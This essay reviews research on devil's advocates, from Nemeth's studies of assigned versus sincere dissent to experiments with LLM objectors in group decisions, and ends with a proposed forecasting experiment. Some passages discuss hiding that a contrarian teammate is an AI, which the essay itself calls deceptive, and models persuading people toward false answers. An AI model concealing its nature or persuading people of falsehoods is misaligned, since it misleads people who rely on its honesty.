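The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent, and describes two experiments comparing them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award for an injury. Everyone favored less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the other members were scripted, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a much higher award. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

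Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that the advocate's real opinion made no difference. People came up with more or better solutions to a management problem when a sincere dissenter argued a position, but not when a devil's advocate used the same script, even if everyone knew that the advocate believed the assigned position.

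The scripts were the same, so the difference must come from how people saw the speaker. Nemeth argues that a role-player shows no conviction, and that there is little point in trying to change the mind of someone who is acting. Outside the laboratory, the arguments may also be weaker because an assigned advocate has little to gain by pressing the case, as Business Standard's *Book Extract* points out.

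Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not accuracy, and other research has found more benefit from assigned dissent. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that assigned dissent reduced groups' preference for information supporting their own view, though less than real disagreement did. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, also found an advantage for real disagreement. The two may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep investing in a losing option when members had started with different preferences and one also played devil's advocate. An organizer should therefore look first for experts who disagree, and treat an assigned objector as an addition.

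### Do people discount a model's objections?

When an organizer tells a model to object, everyone knows that the objection comes from an instruction, just as they would with a human role-player. The model may be easier to dismiss, because people can ignore a machine without being rude. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent called Lisa. When the two people agreed with each other, some saw no need to answer Lisa's disagreement, and one said of their reaction, "well, who cares?" *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people were less willing to adopt a position from a partner they took to be an AI, although this reluctance was weaker when AI agents made up more of the group.

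However, people don't always discount models. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants relied on a model's advice 83% of the time and on another person's 65% of the time. They were alone with their adviser, whereas the people who ignored Lisa had a partner who agreed with them. A panel that has already settled on an answer is more like the people with partners.

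Concealing that the objector is a model might avoid the discount. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), only about 29% of participants correctly identified an undisclosed AI teammate with a contrarian persona. But concealment would deceive an expert panel and corrupt its evidence, because the experts would mistake an instructed objection for a colleague's considered belief.

A more honest way to get something like sincere dissent is to ask several models the panel's question in fresh chats and look for one whose answer differs. If the panel's median is 10% and a model answers 30%, the model's reasons are a real case for a higher number, and the organizer can show them to the panel without assigning anyone a role. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would require a model that doesn't abandon its position as soon as an expert objects.

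### Objecting to the group or to another AI

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment, with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a private prediction and then saw one from RiskComp, a conventional statistical model. After a discussion, everyone could change their answer, and the majority answer became the group's decision.

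In most groups, GPT-3.5 took part in the discussion as an openly labeled devil's advocate. It argued against either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's prediction. In the static version, it posted three short criticisms at the start. In the interactive version, it checked each new message and challenged any reason someone gave for the view it was supposed to oppose.

Of the four versions, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), which is at most about seven percentage points on yes-or-no questions. With four comparisons, one result this close to the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be due to chance. Neither version that argued against the majority had a significant effect.

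Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to persuade a majority, or that challenging people's own views made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive version challenged the group than when it challenged RiskComp. The choice of target may also matter because RiskComp, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data, was right on only about 56% of the cases, so an objection to it had almost an even chance of being correct. If experts will see a model's estimate anyway, a second model that criticizes that estimate may be more useful than one that criticizes the experts.

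Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp did best, but their members gave their own performance the lowest ratings in the experiment. Other measures of workload barely changed. Members of these groups also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. Some participants were irritated when the model repeated itself or kept asking about facts that nobody had, and one group decided to "let the devil dance by its own".

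### A junior member against three seniors

On many real panels, the likely dissenter is also the least powerful member. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, recreated this situation with 48 people in 12 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions favored a safe choice, and one "junior", whose instructions favored a bold one. The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group made two decisions, which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. They made one without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which posted a gentle objection, usually as a question, after about every eight messages.

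When the model raised objections, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, rose only from 5.38 to 5.65, a difference that could be due to chance, and mental workload did not change significantly. One senior found the objections useful at first but "tended to ignore" them later. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved.

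The juniors seem to have benefited mainly from no longer being alone in disagreeing. This fits Nemeth's view, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. A model may be able to have this effect without persuading anyone.

### Speaking for a silent member

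A model can pass on the objections of someone who is afraid to voice them, instead of inventing its own. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a group member sends the model a private message, and the model rewords it and posts it to the group as its own opinion. Between these messages, the model posts objections it has invented, so that the other members can't tell which ones came from a person.

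The same team tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), using the same tasks and roles with 96 people in 24 groups. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups the model only invented objections, and in the other half it also relayed the junior's private messages. Only the junior knew about the private channel. The table gives the juniors' averages, on seven-point scales except in the last row.

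| Juniors | No AI | Invented objections | Invented and relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel was meant to protect the juniors, but it made them feel less safe. They typed somewhat more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages. The interviews suggest that the channel failed because seniors often ignored what the model posted ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and the juniors knew that some of the ignored opinions were theirs. No one had reason to feel rejected when seniors ignored an objection the model had invented. The private channel was also tiring to use, because juniors had to follow the discussion,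 decide what to tell the model, and wait for its next turn.

These averages come from only 12 juniors in each AI condition. The results for invented objections also appear to come from the 2025 experiment, since the juniors' mean and standard deviation for psychological safety are identical in both papers. The two papers should therefore count as one test of invented objections. If the groups are the same, those juniors averaged 3.67 without AI, so the other 12 juniors averaged about 4.83. In that case, the private channel lowered the second group's psychological safety by about 1.7 points, a larger drop than the table shows.

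Neither kind of model changed who won. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

Delphi's anonymous comments help a silent dissenter more, because readers know that a fellow expert believes the argument. If a model rewords these comments to disguise their style, the organizer should still label them as an expert's and let the author approve the wording. On a very small panel, the content may still reveal the author. *Amplifying Minority Voices* warns that giving minority opinions more prominence without checking them could introduce new biases.

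### When the group was right

A devil's advocate has to object even when the group is right, so it will sometimes argue for a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports an experiment in which participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a model that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Expert panels rarely get such feedback, because the answers to their questions may not be known for years.

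True claims had an advantage over false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Experts may be better protected against false claims than these participants, who were often close to guessing. But the same paper cites research in which models convinced people of both true and false statements more effectively than human participants did. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the human persuaders even earned money for succeeding.

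Suppose a group is right 70% of the time, and a devil's advocate reverses 20% of its right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. The group loses 14 percentage points of correct decisions and gains 6, so its accuracy falls to 62%. The devil's advocate improves accuracy only if it is more than about 2.3 times (70 ÷ 30) as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. For a group that is right 90% of the time, the ratio must be above nine.

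Objections can also create false balance, the impression that the evidence is evenly divided when it isn't. Panels could borrow a disclosure from *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas. The researchers told participants that AI counterarguments had been prepared for either answer, and that the AI had not judged their answer to be wrong. Experts who know this can judge an objection on its content, rather than treat its existence as evidence.

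It is less clear whether the model should debate the panel or post its objections once. In the experiments on trust, people were much more likely to change their answers after a conversation with the model than after only seeing its answer. Chiang's only significant gain also came from an interactive version. Debate may make both good and bad objections more persuasive. A short written list with checkable sources seems safer for a panel, especially as experts can read it before they revise their estimates in private.

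### What a forecasting panel would have to measure

No published experiment appears to have tested how a model acting as devil's advocate changes a panel's probabilities. In the professorship experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the facilitator did more than raise objections, and the groups chose a candidate rather than estimating probabilities. Nemeth's injury case involved an amount of money, but the reported effects were on people's thoughts. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on trust, which measured changes in confidence. After four conversations with a model that had been right every time, participants moved an average of 46 points toward a false answer in the fifth conversation. This result comes from 24 students, on the questions they had been least sure about.

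An objector that always argues against the panel's view will also tend to pull the panel's probability estimates toward 50%, a problem that doesn't arise when the panel is choosing between options. Suppose the panel says 80% and the objection moves it to 70%. If such events happen 80% of the time, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.01. If they happen 70% of the time, it improves by 0.01. The objector would therefore help an overconfident panel even with worthless arguments, and an organizer could get the same benefit by adjusting the final number with a formula.

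An experiment would have to separate any real improvement in judgment from the effect of moving estimates toward 50%. Panelists would give private estimates, read the model's objections to the panel's median on a random half of the questions, and estimate again. Researchers would compare the revised estimates with the original ones, and with the originals after a formula had moved them equally far toward 50%. If the objections are useful as arguments, the revised estimates should be more accurate than the formula's, because panelists will move further when the panel was wrong than when it was right. A third group of questions, with evidence for both sides, would show whether the objections need to be one-sided.

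The researchers should also record whether the experts' written reasons contain new considerations or only defend the first estimate, as in Nemeth's study. They should count how many experts argue against the median, since a model might help mainly by making disagreement easier. Because all the experts read the same objections, the researchers should also check whether their errors become more alike.

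In the example above, where events happen 70% of the time, such an experiment would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement of 0.01. That is far more than one panel can answer, but a forecasting tournament could supply them within a year or so.
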